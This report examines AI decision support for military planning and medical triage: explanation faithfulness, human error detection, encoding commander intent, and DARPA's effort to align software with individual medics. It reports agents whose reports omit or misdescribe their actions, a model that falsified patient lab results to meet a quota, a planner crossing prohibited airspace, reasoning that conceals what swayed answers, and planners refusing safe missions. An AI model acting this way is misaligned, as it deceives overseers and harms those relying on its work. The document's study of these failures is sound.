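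Some methods highlight the inputs that mattered most to a model's output. The simplest removes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. Suppose a model gives the eastern road a score of 0.80, which falls to 0.35 without the drone report and to 0.78 without the fuel level. The drone report then has an importance of 0.45 and the fuel level 0.02. This method fails if two reports describe the same truck. Removing either one leaves the score at 0.80 because the other remains, so both appear irrelevant. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each report's effect over all combinations of the other inputs and would give each report 0.225. The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so in practice software estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly.

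Language models can also explain their answers in words, either in a short justification or in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A busy medic would find either easier to read than a list of scores. But the model generates its explanation as likely text, like everything else it writes, and nothing in that process checks the explanation against the computation behind the answer. If the model chose the eastern road because a colonel had said he preferred it, it may still write a sensible explanation that cites the bridge instead.

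*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested for this by planting hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time across 12 models. The rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, as in the colonel's case. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' thinking text acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did, and those may be all an operator sees. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, so the exact figures depend on the scoring. Because the models differ so much, a buyer should test the one it intends to field.

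*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question. This reasoning was 96% as similar as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the exception, and its reasoning did change with its answer. For most of the models tested, then, the reasoning would have given a reader little sign of which answer was coming.

Reports written after the event have a related weakness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared AI coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary omits things, but these were no more complete when a person later had to correct the work. The further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions.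 The study covers only coding, but an uncrewed aircraft that uses a language model to summarise its own sortie could have the same fault, so debriefing officers should work from a log that the model does not write.

For some tasks, designers can build a system so that its explanations always match its reasoning. Young describes a method in which the model turns a question into a computer program and the program produces the answer, so the user sees the reasoning that was actually used. Route software can do something similar by filling in a fixed sentence with the times and constraints it used. This approach suits problems such as estimating drive times, but it doesn't extend to open-ended judgements, such as whether the enemy will shell the road, where a fluent paragraph of explanation is most tempting.

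### When explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help people spot a mistake. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check AI answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had three passages retrieved by a search tool, and one had an explanation from a language model. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

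| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that people who read explanations accepted most of the wrong answers as well as nearly all the right ones. Those who read passages caught twice as many errors, but they also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 2% for those who read explanations. Rejecting a good route delays an ambulance, so the designer has to weigh that mistake against accepting a bad route.

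The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. They therefore measured what happens when readers mistake a defense of an answer for a check on it, and a model told to look for faults might have done better. Still, a vendor who asks a language model to "explain the recommendation" will get much the same kind of justification.

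Evidence seems to help people judge an AI system's claims, provided they look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants rated the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right, but consulted them less often when the screen also offered an explanation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), links from a chatbot's claims to the supporting data made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. The medic's screen should therefore open with the drone image and the time it was taken, and show any paragraph of reasoning only on request.

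*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how well justifications help readers judge a model's answers. It sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without a justification. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how often readers who see the justification judge correctly. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer also judges correctly 90% of the time, but scores only 0.5, the same as guessing. This makes the score a better contract requirement than plain accuracy.

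In a test on 19 students, justifications lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%. Each figure comes from 152 judgements, so the difference is about four answers and could easily be chance. A larger comparison used AI models as readers and found that the most accurate models' mistakes tended to be the hardest to spot. Rewording the justifications did not help, but information from outside them did, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem.

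In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in an AI's reasoning about moral situations and showed one example to each of 800 people. Readers flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of omissions, and 15.5% flagged an error where there was none. A confident tone made readers less likely to spot errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. The error in the DASH 2 plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud was also an omission. An explanation of that plan could have been accurate in every sentence without mentioning the weather. A fixed list of factors, with a blank beside any that the software did not consider, would make such an omission easier to see.

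Most of these participants were students or members of the public paid to take part online, and experts may read explanations differently. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged AI agents by whether they had identified the relevant aircraft and made good plans for them. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of professional standards, and set their trust accordingly. Highlighting the relevant aircraft gave them something to compare with their own judgement. A trained battle manager could use a display in the same way, but a novice would have no independent judgement to compare it with.

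### Explanation in both directions

The experiments so far concern what the machine shows the person. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models a team in which each side explains itself to the other and both improve. The simulation tracks six quantities over time: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, shared situation awareness, trust, the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. Feedback from the AI raises the human's expertise, while workload slows that learning. Feedback from the human raises the AI's competence, while a volatile environment reduces it.

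The equation for authority shows how the model works:

Change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools apply the model to a planned cyber-attack on air defences in a coastal city, which might also cut hospital data links. The team has an hour to judge proportionality, the legal test that weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. For the first 30 minutes, expertise, competence and shared awareness improve. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority, and the balance of advantage over harm turns negative. The balance is positive for only 44% of the hour, and the planners must delay, abort or reconsider.

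No people took part, so the 44% follows from the model's equations and starting values and would change with them. One questionable choice is that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, although the value of disabling an air-defence network does not depend on who assessed the attack. The printed workload equation also seems to have a sign reversed, since it makes workload fall faster when people do more of the work by hand.

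A simulation can still be useful before a trial because it makes designers write down their assumptions and can show which of them matter most. This one suggests checking whether, with real crews, trust falls faster than the rules for withdrawing authority can respond. Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it reproduces behaviour that doctrine would predict, such as withdrawing autonomy under uncertainty, but they wrote that behaviour into the equations. They also cite a less encouraging experiment with people, in which van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found that structured co-learning with a search-and-rescue robot improved people's understanding of their partner but not necessarily the team's performance.

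### Tool or teammate

The goal of mutual understanding makes it natural to call the machine a teammate, an idea researchers have argued about for more than 60 years. Tong traces the argument to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, and to Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described computers as part of a system for extending human abilities.

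The National Academies favor treating the machine as a teammate, for practical reasons. Someone buying a tool may ask only whether it does its job accurately, while someone assembling a team also asks who covers for whom, how members learn that a goal has changed, and whether they have trained together. Those questions lead to requirements that a buyer might otherwise leave out, such as a way for the medic to correct the software about the bridge.

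Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work Tong reviews, wants designers to drop the word "teammate" and build "supertools". He rejects the assumption that more automation means less human control. A digital camera, for example, automates focus and exposure, yet the photographer still decides what the picture looks like. People who share his view also worry that "teammate" leads users to expect things that software may not provide, such as noticing that the plan has stopped making sense and speaking up. The word can also blur responsibility. If an ambulance is sent down a mined road and the medic says "we decided", it is unclear whether a person or the route-planning software chose the road, and the army can discipline only a person. Konaev and colleagues note that the Pentagon's own principles keep humans responsible for what AI systems do.

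Shneiderman makes the better case about the word "teammate", and the National Academies make the better case about the requirements. Software can report its status, accept corrections and hand over a decision when its confidence is low, whether or not anyone calls it a teammate. The word does more harm in training manuals and on screens, where a friendly "I've got this" gives the operator no information about the road. Even the National Academies add a footnote explaining that by AI "self-awareness" they mean only a system's ability to track its own performance. To test the word's effect directly, researchers could give two groups of crews the same software, call it a teammate in one group's manual and a tool in the other's, and count how many bad recommendations each group accepts. They could then ask each crew who was responsible for the mistakes.

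## Turning a commander's intent into instructions a machine can follow

Software with perfect information about the medic's situation could still choose the wrong road if it scored routes only by travel time. As in the example of the lieutenant and the bridge, a plan can score well and still defeat its purpose if the score leaves that purpose out.

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when the score used to train software leaves out a rule it must follow. They trained software by trial and error to plan air strikes in the wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations. The score rewarded destroying targets and bringing crewed aircraft home, with smaller terms for things like fuel. It included no penalty for entering closed airspace, which the rules of engagement prohibited. Software trained on that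 score alone broke at least one limit in 44% of 3,000 test missions, and 1,000 of its 1,325 violations were flights through closed airspace. In one scenario it routed aircraft through closed airspace every time, though this scored only about 5% higher than a legal route.

Writing the limit down may not be enough either. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models tasks with written rules and a performance target. In one task, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, or the trial might be cancelled. Only 30 patients qualified. One model met the quota by rewriting the laboratory results of the other 25 and calling the changes data corrections. Including ineligible patients would weaken the trial's evidence about the treatment. Across the 12 models, the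 rate of such violations ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of at least 25%. All 40 scenarios were civilian, and several of the models now have successors. But a buyer can't assume that a newer model is safer, because when Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, the rate had risen in four families and fallen in five.

The strike planner lacked a rule about closed airspace, whereas the language models already had their rules but needed a barrier outside the model, such as read-only access to the patient records.

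### From a written order to instructions

A commander sending a relief convoy across a river to a clinic might write, "Get the blood and generator fuel to the clinic today so that it can keep treating the wounded. Leave the bridge usable, because the villages on the far bank depend on it." An experienced officer could work from those two sentences, but someone has to break them into parts before software can follow them.

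| Part | For the convoy | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The clinic keeps treating people, and villagers can still cross | The reason for the order, stored with it |
| End state | Usable supplies at the clinic, and a bridge that still carries cars | Tests that someone can check, such as a signed receipt and a bridge inspection |
| Hard limits | Keep out of the minefield, and never cross while civilians are on the bridge | Rules that reject a plan outright |
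| Trade-offs | Arrive early, but not at any cost to the bridge | A value for the bridge, in hours of delay |
| Stopping and asking | No plan meets the limits, or the bridge looks damaged | A trigger, a person to ask, and an action if nobody answers |

Software can't calculate directly with the purpose of a mission, but people need to know it when the plan fails. If a convoy is taking blood to a clinic and a bridge on its route collapses, people who know that the purpose is to supply the clinic could send a helicopter instead. The end state needs a test that a useless delivery would fail. "Trucks at the clinic gate" is a poor test because a load of spoiled blood would pass it.

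Software can check some hard limits against a map and reject a route through a minefield before anyone drives it. Other limits have to allow for chance, because nobody can promise that an old bridge will hold. For these, it matters whether the wording caps violations on average or in each set of conditions. Suppose a plan never breaks a limit in dry weather but breaks it 10% of the time in rain, and it rains on half of all days. The plan meets a 5% cap on average, even though it exceeds that rate whenever it rains. In the wargame, one of the planners that Bagci and colleagues trained broke limits in 3.4% of its missions overall but in 17% of those in one scenario, so a commander about to fly that scenario needs to know its specific rate as well as the average.

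A limit on risk also has to state the period it covers. A 2% chance of wrecking the bridge on each trip becomes a chance of about 45% over 30 trips (1 − 0.98³⁰, if each trip carries the same independent risk).

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates stopping and asking with a fictional casualty evacuation by an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly concealed one. He ranks concealment above speed and tells the vehicle to notify him and recommend an option if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, adding 2–3%, it notifies him and carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to message him but has no signal, takes the detour anyway, and receives his approval partway along it.

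Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, but it also shows that the order did not cover what the vehicle should do if nobody answered. On a 100-minute journey, a 7% detour is only two minutes over the threshold, and few commanders would object. But the order would not have stopped the vehicle from taking a much longer detour by the same reasoning.

### How many hours is the bridge worth?

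The convoy's staff has two plans. In plan A, loaded trucks drive over the bridge and reach the clinic in 3 hours, with a 40% chance of wrecking the bridge. In plan B, soldiers ferry the supplies across in light vehicles, which takes 5 hours and has a 2% chance of wrecking it. Software that scores plans only on time ranks plan A first.

To bring the bridge into the score, let L be the hours of delay that the commander considers as bad as losing the bridge. The cost of each plan is its duration plus the chance of losing the bridge multiplied by L:

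Plan A: 3 + 0.40L

Plan B: 5 + 0.02L

Plan B costs less once 0.38L exceeds 2, which means when L is above about 5.3 hours.

| Value of the bridge (L) | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 3.0 | 5.0 | A |
| 2 hours | 3.8 | 5.0 | A |
| 10 hours | 7.0 | 5.2 | B |
| 24 hours | 12.6 | 5.5 | B |

An engineer can estimate the 40% and a driver can estimate the 3 hours, but neither can work out L, because it depends on how the commander weighs two more hours without blood at the clinic against months without a bridge for the villages. The system therefore has to ask her for L, since a designer who leaves the bridge out of the score sets L to zero, and one who picks a default value makes the commander's decision for her.

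For these two plans, it only needs to know whether she would accept more than about five hours of delay to save the bridge, not the exact number of hours. That threshold depends on the estimates. If the engineer lowered the risk in plan A to 20%, plan B would be better only when L was above about 11 hours (2 ÷ 0.18). A commander who valued the bridge at eight hours should then switch to plan A, so the screen should show her the threshold and the estimates behind it.

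The formula also treats every hour of delay alike. If the clinic will run out of blood in four hours, plan B arrives an hour too late, and no single value of L can account for that deadline. She might make four hours a hard limit, which would leave only plan A. Or she might send the blood ahead on a motorcycle and the fuel by plan B, an option that would be easy to miss if the software had returned only the fastest plan.

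### Four ways to encode the answer

A fixed constraint would reject any plan with, say, more than a 5% chance of wrecking the bridge. That rules out plan A however much time it saves. Constraints therefore suit limits a commander would never trade away, such as legal ones. Bagci and colleagues built a planner that could choose only plans that a separate risk model rated safe enough. It broke limits in 16 of 3,000 test missions, compared with 1,325 for the planner trained on the score alone. When it found an effective plan, it scored almost as well (0.690 against 0.692).

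Its weakness was excessive caution. Standing down breaks no limits, and planners trained with limits often settled for it. In the two hardest scenarios, five of them kept the aircraft back in 23 of 30 cases, although safe and effective plans existed. It takes 59 consecutive trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time, and a planner that retreats after early failures may never complete them. Bagci and colleagues therefore want software to distinguish between cases where no acceptable plan exists and cases where it hasn't found one yet. A commander might cancel the convoy in the first case and order more simulations in the second. Limits also can't replace a purpose. One approved plan broke no limits but destroyed nothing, even though it sent the aircraft out in all 200 test missions.

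A weighted score, like the calculation with L, puts everything on one scale. This makes it possible to distinguish a slightly better plan from a slightly worse one, but it also lets success on one goal offset failure on another. In the wargame, destroying all the targets was worth 0.40 and bringing back all the crewed aircraft 0.35. A mission that destroyed every target and lost every crewed aircraft would therefore score about 0.40 before small adjustments, more than the 0.34 for staying on the ground. Only the separate limit on losses ruled it out. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) argues that weights should come from the decision-maker's own trade-offs, because the weights strongly affect the final decision.

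Most people find it hard to put numbers on such trade-offs, so a third method learns the weights from their choices. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes software that shows a person two solutions, lets them pick one or state no preference, and adjusts its weights to fit. If the convoy's commander picks plan B over plan A, L must be above 5.3 hours. Suppose the staff then offers plan C, which takes 8 hours and carries no risk to the bridge, and she prefers plan A. Then 3 + 0.40L must be less than 8, so L is between 5.3 and 12.5 hours.

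*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) points out that learning preferences in this way is equivalent to learning the parameters of a score, so the method has the same weaknesses as weighted scores. It also assumes that an officer's choices in a quiet exercise predict her choices under fire. DARPA's In the Moment programme investigates whether software can match a person's hard choices at all.

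Commanders already write their intent in plain language, so the most convenient method is to give the order to a language model. Researchers began with the board game Risk. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) used more than 1,000 examples to train a model to turn players' written strategies into goals and constraints, and the model did this better than the average person. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), a language model extracts constraints from similar descriptions, and these guide the search for a plan from the start instead of filtering the results afterwards.

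Military orders are longer than Risk strategies and leave more unsaid. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require, using planning documents for ten fictional crises. Planning experts wrote 1,257 items for grading the results, and the best model got 62% of them right. Overall, the models met 58% of the requirements that a document stated outright but only 33% of those that they had to infer. They did best on constraints (72%) and the higher command's mission and intent (66%), and worst on working out what information the commander would need before deciding (31%). This is a serious weakness for the convoy, because software that does not detect a missing value for the bridge will not request one.

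About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, Claude Opus 5 listed a hostile regime's weaknesses and separately called for releasing evidence of its killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the idea behind the commander's approach. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so staff officers might miss many of the same things.

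Tests on the law of war also found gaps. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) put 519 questions about military law, rules of engagement and ethics to 21 commercial models and reported critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) attributes most of the violations in its scenarios to models failing to identify limits that the context implied.

The convoy could use all four methods. A language model would draft the instructions from the order, paired choices would help the commander set L, fixed rules would reject forbidden plans, and a weighted score would rank the rest. In the evacuation story, the vehicle also repeats its orders back to the commander before it leaves, as a soldier would. Designers should generate this "back-brief" from the limits and weights the planner will use, because a language model summarising the original order could list a limit that never reached the planner.

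### Building intent into the software beforehand

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University propose making this kind of encoding the main form of command over military AI. They call the usual answer, human approval before a machine uses lethal force, "as obvious as it is wrong". Algorithms that position forces and rank targets shape the choice before anyone approves it, as the ranking software did in the DASH experiments. Approving every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

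They would instead translate the commander's authority into constraints and weights that shape everything the software does. They describe its behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often something changes. Slow parts include the commander's intent and policy, and fast parts include reactions to local events. For the convoy, protecting the bridge would be a slow part and steering around a crater a fast one. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The result, S(f), is the system's actual behaviour.

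The spectrum is a helpful picture of goals that should persist while tactics change, but how often something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. A family stepping onto the bridge is a sudden local event, and it should stop the trucks. The weighting function could allow for that only if someone had anticipated it. Annett and Giordano report no test, and an engineer could not build the system from their description. They do not explain how to obtain the weights, and they define S(f) as the system's behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in a caption.

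*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, August 2026) gives the final decision more weight than the earlier proposal by two of its authors. It would have people set the intent, parameters and engagement criteria for machines throughout an operation, and also keep direct control at the point of decision. It treats handing that decision to a machine as an unacceptable loss of accountability. This version of the proposal is better because encoding intent early gives the person better options to approve and doesn't require removing the approval.

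### Does control lie mainly in design?

Michael Santoro, a management professor, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that in high-stakes operations people exercise control mainly when they design a system, because last-minute overrides are least reliable when time is short and mistakes are lethal.

Santoro's example is a threat that intelligence has linked to a white van. Any rule for acting on white vans will miss some dangerous ones or flag some harmless ones. Suppose 10 vans in 1,000 carry explosives. A loose rule might catch nine of them and flag about 50 harmless vans, while a strict rule catches six and flags about 10. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether stopping three more bombs justifies putting about 40 more harmless vans at risk. He wants leaders to make that decision in advance, using doctrine, the rules of engagement and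 the law, so that it doesn't depend on which tired soldier sees the van.

One objection is that war is too varied for anyone to settle such questions beforehand. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, there is little reason to expect one stressed person to do better.

That reply works when the person has only seconds and, as he assumes, no more information than the system. The convoy travels for hours, and its drivers may see that villagers have set up a market on the bridge. A person who knows something the designers didn't, and has time to act on it, can improve on the rule. Even a person with no extra information can sometimes wait or look again. The case for control by design is therefore strong for defence against incoming missiles and much weaker for convoys and most planning.

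He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of second-guessing individual decisions. But the National Academies found that people are poor at monitoring for long periods, so this role would depend heavily on the "assistive technology" he mentions only briefly. Pentagon policy doesn't settle the argument because, as he points out, its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying when people must exercise it.

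### Meaningful human command

Diplomats and lawyers have long debated "meaningful human control", usually taken to mean that a person can supervise a weapon and step in. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) asks how anyone could meet that standard when a machine acts too fast to follow, or so slowly that its operator stops paying attention. She suggests that a commander could sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system, much as patients sign an advance care directive to record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

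The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts by working through simulated missions, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the system's capabilities, the conditions and missions it is cleared for, the commander's goals and risk preferences, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep. For the convoy, the directive could state that the bridge is worth 12 hours of delay, and that the vehicles should wait on the near bank if they lose contact.

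She also reports the main evidence against her idea, which comes from advance care directives. These have helped some patients, but a large body of research finds that they often don't affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few people can foresee them. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions and won't change their minds. Her less controversial examples, such as robots that look for trapped miners, fit that description. Her reply is less convincing for a battlefield, where the situation is usually what changes.

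Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase more broadly. They extend mission command to machines, so that the commander sets the purpose and bounds and the machine works out how to act within them. They argue that this suits war better than constant supervision, which needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. They judge that machines can apply the principle of commander's intent, whereas an earlier assessment by Bunker (2020) had answered "yes and no". Their main support is the evacuation story, which they wrote themselves and in which the vehicle interprets the order correctly. They acknowledge that a real system would need the intent in a form it can act on, and write that machines' understanding is so far "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

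### Unspoken, changing and hidden decisions

Much of a commander's intent is unwritten. Nobody writes "do not block the clinic's only entrance with the trucks", because any officer would know. The low scores on inferred requirements in *MA-Bench* suggest that language models can't yet fill such gaps reliably. Human subordinates learn unspoken rules by training with their commander. For software, the staff can look for these rules before the operation by generating plans that satisfy every written instruction and asking the commander which she would reject. Each rejection points to a missing rule. This will catch common omissions but not the rare ones, so the software still needs a general instruction to stop when the situation looks unfamiliar.

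Intent also changes during operations. Suppose engineers open a second bridge while the convoy is loading, and L falls from 24 hours to 2. Plan A is now better, but software using the old value will still choose plan B. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, partly addresses this. It keeps the original intent unchanged and stores each revision as a new version, along with the authority behind the request. An ambiguous instruction can trigger a request for clarification. A military version would also need expiry times, since a vehicle out of contact can't detect that its instructions are out of date.

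Early encoding can also hide who decided. If a contractor's engineer sets L to two hours as a default, the software will recommend plan A. When the bridge collapses, the commander can truthfully say that she approved the recommended route, and the engineer that he only set a default. Santoro replies that everyone in the chain is accountable to a different degree, and that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. That may work for a court, but if responsibility is spread across an engineer, a procurement officer and a commander, it may be hard to find anyone who actually chose two hours. Devitt's signed directive deals with this better, provided it includes the value as a number and the commander knew what effect that number would have. Devitt warns that consent based on partial information doesn't make a commander responsible. The record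 should therefore show who set L, when, and which plans it would change.

Even a signed number may hide a disagreement. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in another essay for the Modern War Institute that leaders have to build shared understanding deliberately, because software cannot produce it. People can look at the same display and reach incompatible conclusions if they have different assumptions, authorities and incentives. Faster analysis then leads to "tempo without coherence". He warns against asking an AI system for the best course of action before the staff has agreed on the problem. If an adversary closed the waters around an island chain, for example, leaders would first need to decide on their political objectives and how much risk of escalation to accept.

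Farnell argues from experience and the 1991 Gulf War, without measurements, but the convoy illustrates his point. A logistics officer who has to keep the clinic supplied might value the bridge at two hours, and a civil affairs officer who works with the villages might say 24. Using their average, 13, would lead to plan B, and nobody would notice that they disagreed. Farnell suggests using AI tools to expose such differences. Here, the staff could ask each officer to write down a value for L before seeing the plans. If the answers fall on both sides of 5.3, the commander should settle the disagreement before the convoy leaves.

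## Checking whether a machine decides as its commander would

A staff can ask its officers how much a single bridge is worth, but a medic who reaches an ambushed patrol may face a dozen hard choices in ten minutes, with no time to put a number on each. In the Moment (ITM), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tries to predict her choices instead. Researchers measure how she tends to settle hard cases, set a language model to decide the same way, and ask whether she would delegate decisions to it.

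DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) limits the In the Moment (ITM) programme to decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists, so testers can't mark the software's answers as correct or incorrect. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, borrowed an approach from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers there compare the software's outline with outlines that several experts drew, and accept it if it regularly falls within their range. ITM also tries to match the software to one particular person within the range.

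Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. This is closer to reliance than to an attitude, although a medic who says in an experiment that she would delegate has not actually delegated a patient's care. Turek looks for the basis of trust in human characteristics that software could copy, such as risk tolerance and values, whereas engineers usually expect trust to depend on things like the error rate.

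### Four attributes and a target profile

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how a person makes hard choices. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report ITM's results for four such attributes. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that would reveal it |
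|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treating a drunk driver or the person he hit |
| Affiliation focus | How far she favours patients with closer ties to her own unit | Treating a soldier from her company or one from an allied army |
| Personal safety | How much priority she gives her own safety | Going to a casualty now or waiting for the shooting to stop |
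| Search or stay | How far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has | Leaving a patient to check a second vehicle |

The medic's choices in a set of scenarios give her a profile, with a value for each attribute. The software company Kitware then sets its decision-maker to that profile. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Steerable Pluralism*, where they tested it on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers. A language model reads a scenario and scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, using five similar examples as a guide and writing out its reasoning before each score. The software then calculates which option's scores are closest to the target profile, using Euclidean distance.

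Suppose a drunk corporal from the medic's unit crashes a truck, injuring himself and a soldier from another unit. The model scores "treat the corporal first" at 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and "treat the other soldier first" at 0.9 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation.

| Medic's profile | Distance to "corporal first" | Distance to "other soldier first" | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
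| Merit 0.9, affiliation 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.10 | Other soldier |
| Merit 0.4, affiliation 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.94 | Corporal |

The language model only supplies the scores, so a reviewer can inspect them, and the same scores work with any medic's profile. But the calculation does not include how badly either man is hurt unless the designers add severity as another attribute or apply a separate rule.

The alignment score measures how closely the software's decisions match the medic's. In its simplest form, it is 1 if both make the same choice and 0 if they make opposite ones. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) used this form for another ITM study. The score depends heavily on the cases. If eight cases out of ten have an obvious answer, software with no information about the medic will match her on those eight and probably on one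 of the others by luck. A score of 90% would then be no evidence that the software had captured her way of deciding.

Language models readily adopt such profiles. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) instructed models to be high or low on each of six attributes and tested them on 62 triage scenarios. The best model, a version of Llama 2 now several generations old, chose the matching option 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about half the time without instructions. One of the low targets was low fairness, which can mean favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. The technique includes no check on whether a leaning should be copied or corrected.

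### What 64 military medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results from 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions from an AI system set to a similar profile, one set to a very different profile, and a baseline with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

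Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 (189 ratings) when the systems matched participants on one attribute and 0.23 (256 ratings) when they matched on several. Chance is unlikely to explain either correlation.

The relationship is weak, though. Squaring the correlations, 0.22 and 0.23, gives the share of the variation in trust that alignment accounts for, which is about 5%. Other sources of variation might include how trusting a medic is in general, how she uses a rating scale and which cases she saw. Using the alignment score to predict her trust ratings would reduce the typical error by only about 2.5%.

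When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.22, though it sounds much stronger. Suppose five medics rate the baseline 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of ten, and each rates the aligned system two-thirds of a point higher. All five would choose the aligned system, yet alignment would account for only 5% of the variation in their ratings, because ratings vary far more between medics than between systems. A forced choice removes the differences between medics because each medic compares the two systems directly.

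The 85% is therefore good evidence that medics prefer software that decides as they do over software with no profile. It also meets the goal for ITM's second phase, which was to raise the preference from 60% to 85%, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. But both options were AI systems, so the figure doesn't show whether a medic would choose either over a colleague or over deciding for herself. DARPA's original plan included decisions by a human triage professional as a control, and that comparison would be more useful to a buyer. Two of the co-authors work for Kitware, so a repeat by researchers outside the programme would add confidence.

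Smith and colleagues found a similar effect in 263 civilians with no triage training. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 among the 45 they recruited through an online work platform and 0.15 among the 218 from Reddit, which accounts for about 5% and 2% of the variation in trust. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the software made the same choice as the participant. The results don't support Smith and colleagues' suggestion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the software, because neither test for such a combined effect came close to statistical significance (p = 0.89 and 0.36).

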